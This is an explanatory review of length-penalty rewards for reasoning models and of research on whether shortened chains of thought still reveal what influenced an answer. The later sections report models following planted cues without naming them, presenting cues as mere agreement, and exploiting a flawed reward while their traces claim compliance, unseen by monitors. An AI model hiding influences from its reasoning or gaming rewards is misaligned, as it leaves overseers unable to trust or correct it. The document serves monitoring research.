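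The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more.

For its model Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI compared each response with the others to the same problem. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, give the formula:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

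A correct response gets $\lambda_i$ and an incorrect one gets $\min(0, \lambda_i)$. The trainer multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, multiply correctness by one minus a penalty:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

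The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem, so the penalty is no harsher on a hard problem with long solutions than on an easy one. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct response one standard deviation longer than the mean gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.73, or 0.71. A correct response one standard deviation shorter than the mean gets 0.89, and an incorrect response gets 0.

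The table applies all four formulas to five invented responses to one problem. The cut-off is 4,000 tokens, the target length is 2,000 tokens, the Kimi weight is 1, and Arora and Zanette's weight is 0.4. The correct responses have a mean length of 3,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000.

| Response | Cut-off | Target length (L1) | Relative length (Kimi k1.5) | Correctness times penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
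| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |

The cut-off treats a correct answer that exceeds the length limit as a failure. L1 penalizes an answer equally for being 1,000 tokens under the target or 1,000 tokens over it. Both L1 and the Kimi formula penalize a long wrong answer more than a short wrong one.

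### How many tokens the penalties save

Arora and Zanette took a 7-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. Each cell gives the average response length and the accuracy.

| Penalty weight | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 tokens, 92.6% | 4,044 tokens, 93.3% | 13,173 tokens, 55.7% |
| 0 | 1,346 tokens, 93.6% | 3,340 tokens, 92.7% | 11,725 tokens, 53.7% |
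| 0.1 | 813 tokens, 91.7% | 2,824 tokens, 92.1% | 10,893 tokens, 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249 tokens, 88.9% | 1,978 tokens, 88.3% | 9,209 tokens, 53.3% |
| 0.4 | 106 tokens, 82.3% | 1,719 tokens, 83.3% | 9,832 tokens, 51.3% |

Halving the tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 points on MATH500, at different penalty weights. On AIME, no weight cut tokens by more than about 30%. Training without a penalty also shortened responses by 11% to 17%, so not all of the saving is due to the penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest that responses shortened without a penalty because the model had not been trained with reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy.

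Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can assign any probability to any response. Real models need the text to find the answer. Suppose responses one standard deviation longer than the mean are right 90% of the time, and those one standard deviation shorter only 75%. With a length-penalty weight of 0.4, the long responses earn an average reward of 0.71 × 0.90 = 0.64 and the short ones 0.89 × 0.75 = 0.67, so training pushes towards the shorter, less accurate responses. With a weight of 0.1, the long ones earn more, 0.83 against 0.73. Accuracy can therefore fall even though every right answer earns more than every wrong one. The accuracy losses of about 10 points at a weight of 0.4 fit this, though Arora and Zanette think the length probably fell too fast for the model to adapt.

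Hou and colleagues' cut-off gave larger savings on hard problems. These are averages over four maths tests, after the final round at 2,000 tokens:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

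The first model had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Further reinforcement learning tends to improve such models, so its results probably understate the accuracy lost to the length penalty. The other two had already had reinforcement learning. The paper's introduction gives their loss as 2%, but the table shows losses of 2.5 and 3.2 points. On AIME, QwQ-32B lost 6.3 points.

Even after training with a 2,000-token limit, QwQ-32B averaged 7,631 tokens per AIME problem. Hou and colleagues see this as evidence that the model can still reason at length when it needs to. Another possible explanation is that all its responses to a hard problem exceed the limit and get zero reward, so the model gets no signal about how to shorten them.

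Aggarwal and Welleck's 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed within about 3% of the requested length on average on maths, but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. The version trained to hit an exact length was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without length control. L1-Max, the version trained to stay under a maximum length, closed that gap. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver trained its own reasoning model with both rewards, using about 300 steps of the exact-length reward and then 100 of the maximum-length reward.

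### Whether there is a best length

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a target of 4,000 tokens and trained on easier problems, with more rollouts per problem. They tested seven Qwen3 models on AIME 2025, with eight attempts per problem. Four of them are below.

| Model | Tokens | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14,900 to 8,900 | 13.3% to 24.6% | 26.7% to 36.7% |
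| Qwen3-8B | 17,900 to 12,800 | 65.8% to 67.1% | 86.7% to 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6,900 to 5,100 | 60.8% to 60.8% | 83.3% to 76.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 17,300 to 14,800 | 84.2% to 86.3% | 96.7% to 96.7% |

Average accuracy held or rose for all seven models, but for three of them, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell. The drop is only one or two problems out of 30, so it could be noise, but it is also consistent with the shorter responses having become more alike.

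*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length controls, including Arora and Zanette's, on three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The accuracy of individual responses peaked at an intermediate length, while the accuracy of the most common answer across samples kept improving as responses got longer.

These two results are compatible. Suppose medium-length responses give the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Longer responses give the right answer 40% of the time, but the other 60% are spread over many different wrong answers. A single long response is less likely to be right than a medium-length one, but a vote among many long responses picks the right answer, while a vote among many medium-length ones picks the wrong answer. The best length therefore depends on whether the developer uses one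 response or takes a vote among several. Generating several long responses, however, uses up the tokens that the penalty was meant to save.

### How a blunt penalty suppresses exploration

When all eight rollouts on a hard problem are wrong, their correctness rewards are equal, so only length separates them under the Kimi formula. The update then makes the short wrong responses more likely than the long ones. Over many such problems, the model learns to give up sooner, even though these are the problems where a longer search would help most.

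Moonshot AI avoided this by adding the length reward only late in training. Yuan and colleagues used it from the start, on logic puzzles, with weights from 1 down to 0.01. Accuracy suffered and responses quickly became very short. With a weight of 0.1, a measure of variety in wording and sentence structure also declined during training.

Turning the weight down can fail for a purely arithmetical reason. If all the responses in a group are right, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. The algorithm behind R1-Zero divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, so the weight cancels out. Arora and Zanette work out a case where the rewards spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. The shortest response then gets a score of

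$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. When they trained with this scaling, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out.

Yuan and colleagues make three changes to the Kimi formula. First, the length reward applies only to right answers, and only those answers set the shortest and longest lengths. Second, a right response within a set distance of the shortest one, 200 tokens in their test, gets no penalty. Third, the penalty switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best accuracy so far. On logic puzzles, these changes cut response length by 40% and raised test scores by 14%. On maths, they cut length by 33% with about the same performance. Both reductions are averages over all of training, so they measure how much less text the model generated during training, not how much shorter the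 final model's responses are.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two similar safeguards. One method penalises length only after the model reaches a target accuracy, and another limits the bonus for short correct answers to prevent "length collapse" early in training. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards brevity only when every rollout for a question is correct, whereas *APR* discards such groups because the weight cancels out in them. Both choices are defensible. Questions the model always gets right are the safest ones on which to shorten reasoning, but the standard algorithm also gives the trainer the least control there over how strongly to encourage brevity.

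LASER (2025) adapts its length penalty to a problem's difficulty, which it judges by the share of correct answers in a group. LEASH (2025) adjusts the strength of its penalty during training. Wu and colleagues compared LASER with the Kimi formula on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 2,000 tokens at test time, the Kimi formula did very well because it had forced the model to fit within that limit. With a limit of 32,000, its accuracy collapsed, while LASER's dipped and then recovered during training.

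Training with a length penalty has been described as having two stages, in which length falls quickly and accuracy then improves at roughly constant length. Evaluating a model halfway through training can therefore make the penalty look more harmful than it is, and evaluating it under a tight token limit can make the penalty look harmless.

The same study shows that excluding wrong responses from training has a different effect from giving them zero reward. Its basic reward gave 1 to right responses of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to everything else. When Wu and colleagues left wrong responses out of the update, the reward distinguished only between short and long right responses. Nothing discouraged short wrong answers any more, and the model shortened its responses by abandoning reasoning.

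Training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time caused a similar collapse. The researchers attribute this partly to a length penalty on wrong responses, but their reward gives every wrong response 0 regardless of length. Their other explanation, that the rare correct responses were all short and the model overfitted to that, fits the reward better. Training on only the easier problems was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on the full set. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) still regards it as an open question why length penalties applied only to correct answers resist collapse.

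### Charging only for the text after the answer

All of these rewards count every token alike. *APR* charges only for the tokens between the sentence where the final answer first appears and the end of the trace. If that stretch has $L_{\text{tail}}$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot (1 - \beta L_{\text{tail}})$$

with a floor of zero. The weight $\beta$ was 0.0002 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0005 for the 7-billion one. Take two right responses of 3,000 tokens, one that reaches its answer at token 2,800 and one that reaches it at token 1,000. Arora and Zanette's formula pays them the same. With $\beta$ at 0.0002, *APR* pays 0.96 and 0.60.

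*APR* penalises checks on a finished answer but not checks on intermediate steps, made before there is an answer. It also doesn't penalise a check that corrects a wrong answer, because the final answer then first appears after the check. But the model can't predict which checks will find an error.

An earlier example had a model whose first answer was right in 92 of 100 runs, and whose checks repaired 3 answers and spoiled 1. Under *APR*'s reward the 91 answers that the check merely confirms pay for its tokens, so the check is worth making only if

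$$91\,(1 - \beta t) + 3 > 92$$

where $t$ is its length in tokens. That gives about 110 tokens at the lower weight and 44 at the higher one. Any longer check loses reward on average, although it makes the model more accurate.

*APR* also measured how much text several trained models still write after their answer. Multiplying its average trace lengths by its average redundant shares gives a rough estimate of the text before and after the answer, here for 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH500.

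| Model | Tokens up to the answer | Tokens after it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,310 | 1,080 | 85.1% |
| L1-Max | 1,020 | 590 | 84.8% |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.1 | 1,070 | 370 | 81.8% |
| ThinkPrune | 970 | 340 | 83.1% |
| LASER | 1,110 | 330 | 82.8% |
| *APR* | 1,000 | 180 | 84.7% |

The penalties on total length mostly removed text after the answer. *APR* removed more of that text, but it also shortened the text before the answer by about a quarter, even though its formula doesn't penalize that part. One likely cause is that *APR*'s training algorithm has its own mild penalty for overlong responses. On this evidence, a penalty on total length removes no more of the derivation than a targeted one.

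The figures may make *APR* look better than it is, because it used the same word-based rules to find the answer in training and in this test. A model trained with that reward could learn to state its answer without the words the rules match, and the test would then count no redundant text, even if some remained.

*APR*'s reported accuracy gain of 16.3% for the small model is relative and amounts to about 7 percentage points averaged over five tests. Much of it comes from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response, which cut off 351 of the original model's 480 attempts at AIME 2024. On that test, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and *APR*'s version scored 44.0%. Arora and Zanette measured 55.7% for the original with a limit of 32,000 tokens. So *APR*'s model does better under a tight token limit, but these results don't show that it reasons better.

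Leaving less text after the answer doesn't guarantee a more accurate model either. With ShorterBetter, which uses the shortest correct response in each group as its target, 13.1% of the text in the 7B model's MATH500 traces came after the answer, compared with 23.7% for *APR*. But the ShorterBetter model's accuracy was 82.6%, below the original model's 86.7% and *APR*'s 90.3%.

Stepwise penalties refine the idea by penalizing steps more heavily the less they contribute to the answer, wherever they fall in the trace. These penalties depend on a good estimate of each step's contribution, and the intervention experiments showed that a step can easily look useless when another step backs it up. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses a cruder split, with one penalty on reflection and another on total length. The two weights add up to a fixed amount, divided between them depending on the problem's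 complexity.

### The text that disappears

Arora and Zanette asked their 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1 before and after training. The original model reached its answer within a few sentences by combining two apples, then went through blocks, a number line, fingers, set theory, Python, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms, litres of water, tally marks, Roman numerals and Euclid. The trained model identified the two numbers, added them and gave the sum in three sentences.

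In the trace for 1 + 1, the length penalty removed restatement, repeated solving and repeated questions about whether some context might change the answer. But that trace comes from the model trained with a weight of 0.4, which also lost about 10 points on GSM8K and MATH500. Asking whether the answer always holds doesn't help with 1 + 1, but it would presumably have helped with some of the problems the model then got wrong.

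Aggarwal and Welleck compared word frequencies in one model's responses at requested lengths of 512 and 4,096 tokens. After adjusting for length, words for self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in the long responses, and words that draw conclusions were 2 to 10 times as frequent. Most words for exploring alternatives were less frequent, though "alternatively" was not. If the adjustment is per token, a response eight times as long contains about sixteen times as many checking words. So when a model has to be brief, checking shrinks faster than the rest of the trace, and most exploration words make up a larger share of it.

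## Whether a shorter trace still shows what influenced the answer

Length penalties mostly remove text that comes after the answer, along with some of the checking. A developer may be glad to lose that text, but an overseer reads a trace partly to find out whether something improper influenced the model, such as a user's opinion or a flaw in the grading. Shortening the trace might remove the only sentence that mentions the influence, or it might remove only padding. Researchers test this by planting an influence themselves, so they know what to look for in the trace.

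### The hint test

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to one particular answer without giving a good reason for it, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model moved to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the trace in those cases presents the cue as a reason for the answer.

For the hall with 39 broken seats, the cue might be "A professor of mathematics thinks the answer is 359." If the model answers 369 without the cue and 359 with it, the cue probably caused the change. An overseer who reads a new trace containing only the line "408 minus 39 is 359" would see an arithmetic mistake and no sign of the cue.

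The model may not need to write about a cue to use it, since Cox and colleagues found that the answer is often readable before the trace begins. Macar and colleagues suggest that an unmentioned hint might lead the model to reasoning it would otherwise reject as flawed, or might add a slight bias that accumulates without being stated. The gradual rise of the hinted answer in their experiment fits the second explanation better.

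The trace is still far more revealing than the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched both for keywords that acknowledge a hint, and for gpt-oss-120b found them in 93.0% of traces and 0.0% of answers. The paper treats its keyword counts as a rough guide, but a gap that wide leaves little doubt about the direction. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no practically meaningful link between this gap and the length of the trace. The type of hint mattered much more. The gap appeared in 38.7% of cases for hints that invite the model to please someone, and in 72.2% for another type. The traces varied in length naturally, so these results don't show what happens when training makes traces shorter.

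### The g-mean² score

Detection rate alone is a poor score, because a monitor that flags every trace catches every influence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) uses g-mean², which also counts false alarms. This squared geometric mean is the rate at which the monitor flags real influence multiplied by the rate at which it leaves traces without it unflagged.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the version for hint tests. It begins with the fraction of cued answers that the cue must have caused:

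$$R = \frac{P(\text{cued answer with the cue}) - P(\text{cued answer without it})}{P(\text{cued answer with the cue})}$$

Let $d$ be the share of cued answers that the monitor flags when the cue is present. Let $t_0$ be the share of traces without the cue that it leaves unflagged, and $t_1$ the share that it leaves unflagged when the cue is present but the model gives some other answer. Then

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{t_0\, t_1}$$

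Suppose the model answers the hall question 100 times without the professor's opinion and 100 times with it.

| Runs | Number of runs | Runs the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 100 (20 answer 359) | 10 |
| With the cue, answer 359 | 80 | 48 |
| With the cue, another answer | 20 | 2 |

The model would have answered 359 about 20 times anyway, so the cue accounts for about 60 of the 80 cued answers, and $R$ is 0.75. The monitor flags 48 of the 80, so $d$ is 0.60 and the first factor is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Both $t_0$ and $t_1$ are 0.90, so the score is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. A monitor that always flags or never flags scores 0.

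Monitors can get high scores more easily when the cue is weak. If the cue raises the share of 359 answers from 60% to 80%, $R$ is 0.25. A monitor that flags a random quarter of traces then gets a first factor of 1 and a score of 0.75. Because the first factor is capped at 1, a monitor's detection rate could also fall from 80% to 30% without changing that factor. So a stable score is stronger evidence of stable detection when the cue has a large effect.

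### Some cues are easier to see than others

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models the same nudge in two forms. One was a casual remark, for example that one of two airlines had drawn criticism for its labour practices. In the other, the user told the model to act on the nudge and to hide that it had done so. A monitor built on GPT-5 was told which nudge to look for and read the traces.

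The monitor caught the open instruction's influence more easily because the models tended to discuss the instruction in their traces. It detected 60% to 94% of the changes the instruction caused. For the casual remark, detection was 41 to 46 points lower on two of the four tasks and 11 points lower on a third. The g-mean² scores for the casual remark were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for hard multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for coding. Duzan and Stickland put the average for OpenAI's suite at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so the first three scores are well below it.

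In a further test, they replaced the remark with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For example, the airline operates under another company's licence, that company uses a contractor, and the contractor has withheld overtime pay. They checked that the models could connect such facts only by reasoning in writing. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

This result suggests that a length penalty is more likely to hide a cue the model can use without written reasoning than one whose implications it has to work out in the trace, because those steps are harder to drop. But the monitor still missed about half of the changes in the chain test, so a trace may not present a cue as the reason for the answer even when the model needs the text to use that cue.

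### The case that length penalties hide influence

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces tend to be easier to monitor, according to Duzan and Stickland, who ran their own models at high reasoning effort partly for that reason. This correlation doesn't settle how training for brevity affects monitorability, because a model that writes a long trace for a hard question differs in many ways from one that has learned to write less. The correlations also don't all agree. In hint tests on reasoning models, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that shorter traces were more often faithful.

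According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalising any trace longer than a fixed threshold. Once a trace reaches the threshold, each further sentence lowers the reward. A sentence about what influenced the model then takes space from sentences that help it get the answer right, and nothing in the reward favours keeping it. The toy tasks show that length penalties can reduce monitorability, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

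NeuronFeed, a news site, describes a study that trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different lengths. The models mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often in compressed traces, but the hints influenced their final answers nearly as much as before. This pattern would be especially worrying for people who oversee models by reading their reasoning. However, a news summary is weak evidence, and the figures depend on what the study counted as a mention.

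Arora and Zanette also reported that their length penalty reduced faithfulness. They searched the traces for words from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor", and counted a trace as faithful if it contained them. Two researchers later repeated the check and reached the opposite conclusion.

### The case that they need not

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report that MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability when they penalised the number of words in the trace. Some of the models in that study did learn to reason in Chinese while reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading). One possible reason is that Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would record a long passage as a few words. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow such a trace, but a model may satisfy a length penalty in a way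 its designer did not intend.

Two researchers rechecked Arora and Zanette's result in a short project in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on maths problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, then ran the hint test on about 5,000 MMLU questions. A judge model counted a trace as faithful only if it used the hint to justify the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose roughly linearly as the models' traces got shorter.

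The two sides disagree largely because they scored traces differently. The table shows 100 invented runs before a length penalty and 100 after it. In all of them, the model switched to the professor's answer.

| Text of the trace | Mentions the professor | Gives her as the reason | Runs before | Runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor says 359 and she would know, so 359. | Yes | Yes | 20 | 35 |
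| The professor says 359, but I should work it out. 408 minus 39 is 359. | Yes | No | 60 | 20 |
| 408 minus 39 is 359. | No | No | 20 | 45 |

Faithfulness fell from 80% to 55% when measured by keyword search, but rose from 20% to 35% when measured by a judge that looks for a stated reason. Both results are correct because they measure different things. A trace that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore her is misleading about what caused the answer, but a careful reader can still see from it that her opinion was in the prompt and that the answer matches it. With shorter traces, an overseer would see fewer of these warning signs but more open admissions that the opinion influenced the answer.

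The two researchers showed that this can happen with real models by running both kinds of scoring on Arora and Zanette's trained models. With the keyword method, they reproduced the earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one model. With the stricter method, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased. The rates also changed considerably when they moved the hint to the start, middle or end of the prompt, so two studies with the same scoring rule might still disagree if they placed the hint differently.

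Faithfulness may have risen because short traces were more faithful to begin with and the penalty made the model produce more of them. To test this, the researchers grouped the traces by length and calculated how faithful the original model would have been with the trained model's mix of lengths. The change in lengths accounted for about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty. The rest of the increase appeared among traces of the same length, and the researchers did not find out why. Among traces of similar length, those with more uses of "wait" were more often faithful, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion from this.

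The experiment is limited because it counts only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, and training may change which questions those are. It also has no measure of false alarms, such as a trace that credits the hint even though the model would have given that answer anyway. However, it compares the penalised models with models that had the same maths training but no length penalty, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of further training.

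### Three penalties on three models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, an open model from another family, on 2,223 competition maths problems. They used ThinkPrune's cut-off, L1's target length and the Kimi formula as rewards, all described earlier. They measured faithfulness and monitorability separately, on tasks outside mathematics.

Their measure of faithfulness is how much the trace helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Three other models act as predictors. Each sees a question, the tested model's answer and a second, similar question, and guesses how the tested model will answer the second question. The predictors do this once without the first trace and once with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are their accuracies in the two conditions, the normalised gain is

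$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For Qwen3-4B before training, the predictors were right 66.6% of the time without the trace and 77.5% with it. The trace therefore closed 32.7% of the gap to perfect accuracy (10.9 of 33.4 points).

No trace can make a model's answer fully predictable if the answer varies between samples. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and recorded how often they matched the most common one. The table gives the normalised gain, then this consistency rate after the slash.

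| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% / 90.9% | 32.7% / 89.1% | 38.4% / 91.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% / 91.3% | 29.0% / 87.9% | 38.5% / 91.5% |
| Kimi formula | 33.1% / 90.9% | 23.0% / 84.9% | 29.7% / 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% / 89.4% | 24.6% / 88.0% | 21.5% / 84.7% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% / 89.3% | 24.3% / 87.1% | 21.3% / 84.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% / 87.8% | 26.4% / 86.2% | 20.3% / 83.2% |

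Faithfulness was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 trained settings. The exceptions include some with much shorter traces. For example, the Kimi formula cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly raised the gain.

Most of the loss comes from inconsistency. Before training, Qwen3-4B reached 32.7% out of a possible 64.0%, about half of its ceiling. After training with the Kimi formula, the ceiling fell to 49.2%. The same proportion of the new ceiling is about 25%, so the lower ceiling alone accounts for 7.6 of the 9.5 points lost. By this calculation, the ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings. Across all 15 settings, the change in the gain correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in trace length (0.46).

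The L1 rows also support this. Each model trained with L1 answered under three token budgets, so its three rows differ in budget but not in training. Olmo3-7B-Think lost about 17 to 18 points of faithfulness at every budget, and slightly more at 3,000 tokens than at 512. Longer traces did not restore it, which suggests that training had changed how steadily the model answers.

In one test, the Olmo model had to judge whether a patient has diabetes. Before L1 training, it said yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it said yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. In its traces for prediabetic patients, it still presented glucose as the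 main risk factor. The gain from reading the traces fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

These comparisons are with the models before any of this training, so some of the inconsistency may come from the extra maths training rather than the penalty. The effect also varied by task. Consistency and faithfulness both rose on a bank-marketing task for Qwen3-4B trained with L1, and on a breast-cancer task for Qwen3-8B.

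Inconsistency explains most of the loss, but a more important problem for an overseer is that traces can mislead predictors when the model changes its answer. On pairs of questions where this happened, even the untrained models' traces made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, although a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk. The untrained Olmo model's trace for the first patient dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose, so the predictors expected the same answer for the second, but the model changed its answer. After training, accuracy on such pairs fell by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

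### Sycophancy and medical cues

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with hint tests and g-mean². The first test was for sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they seem to want. The model had to help with a decision after seeing the user's views, either in a short profile or in raw material such as emails. Traces became up to 70% shorter, yet no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version. Even the shortest traces began by describing the user and then connected the answer to the user's views. The training did not make the models more sycophantic.

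Because the score is capped, a small decline might not show up in it. For Qwen3-8B before training, material that only implied the user's views raised the chance of the matching answer by 0.27 on average. On a question where that chance rose from 50% to 77%, $R$ would be 0.35, and the detection rate could fall from 90% to 40% without lowering the score. The wording of the traces makes such a fall unlikely, but the scores alone don't rule it out.

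The second test used 150 medical exam questions with five options. The cue named a wrong option and claimed that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured it. For most trained models, g-mean² fell by 0.1 or less. With L1 at the 512-token budget, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The cue's influence disappeared from the traces in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue rose from 6% before training to 40% after. In one question, a boy develops muscle rigidity and a high fever after surgery, and the right treatment is dantrolene. The cue said that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine, but the untrained one named the cue as its reason, while the trained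 one gave clinical reasons in its shorter trace. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own conclusion, which it did in 37% of responses, up from 11%.

That version of Qwen3-4B also followed the cues more often. The claim about colleagues raised the chance of the cued answer by 0.31, compared with 0.21 before training. A stronger effect raises $R$, which lowers the score slightly even if the traces show the cue's influence just as well. If the model had picked the wrong option 5% of the time without the cue, the stronger effect alone would lower the score from 0.87 to about 0.82, so most of the fall must come from changes in the traces.

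Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on how far training compresses traces relative to the original model, not on their absolute length. Their main evidence is that Olmo3-7B-Think with the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune but scored lower, at 0.49 against 0.83. Across all settings, the loss correlated with relative compression at 0.68. Within one model, relative and absolute length fall together, so only comparisons between models can separate their effects. Three models from two families are too few to do that with confidence, because the families may differ in how often their traces discuss a cue.

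Under L1 budgets, Qwen3-4B's monitorability held up well at 3,000 tokens and fell as the budget shrank, although the same trained model wrote all the traces. So whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer seems to depend on how briefly the model answers at the time. Raising the budget might therefore recover the lost mentions, but it would not restore the model's consistency, because the inconsistency persisted at every budget.

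### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "faithfulness". The two researchers who found that faithfulness rose with compression measured whether the trace gives the hint as a reason, which is close to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how well the trace predicts the model's answers to other questions. A model's traces could cite hints more often and predict its other answers less well, so the two findings are compatible.

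The scoring rule explains most of the dispute with Arora and Zanette, but not the loss on medical questions, where the monitor also checked whether the cue had influenced the answer. A cue that the trace presented as merely agreeing with the answer didn't count as a reason. The kind of cue may explain more of this loss. On a general exam question, "the professor says B" can be a complete and very short justification, so a short trace could be more likely to give the cue as the reason. A medical question includes symptoms that the model can use to make a plausible case for almost any option, and a short trace may have room for that case or the cue, but not both.

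The studies also shortened the traces in different ways. The two researchers' reward trains the model to be brief, and the most similar method in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study, the Kimi formula, usually reduced monitorability only a little. The large losses came from L1, which puts a token limit in the prompt when the model answers. Kaufmann and colleagues' penalty starts at a threshold, and MacDermott and colleagues' is based on word count.

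The studies also measure compression on different tasks. The two researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output by about 85%, which sounds more severe than the 70% cuts that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe. But they measured compression on maths problems and faithfulness on exam questions, where the traces may have shrunk less. They expected the upward trend in faithfulness to break down at some greater compression, but could not shorten the traces further without damaging the model. If faithfulness does drop beyond that point, which remains untested, their result would be compatible with the medical one.

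### Influences that nobody planted

A hint test covers only influences that are in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a monitor can do well on such a test by matching the cue in the prompt to its mention in the trace. To prevent this, they put the influence in the training instead. They trained two copies of each model, one with the right reward and one with a flawed reward, then gave both the same prompts.

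In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward was given only to responses that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit every time, while their traces mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the flawed reward, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. The experiment had no length penalty, so a trace can omit what the model learned in training even without pressure to be brief.

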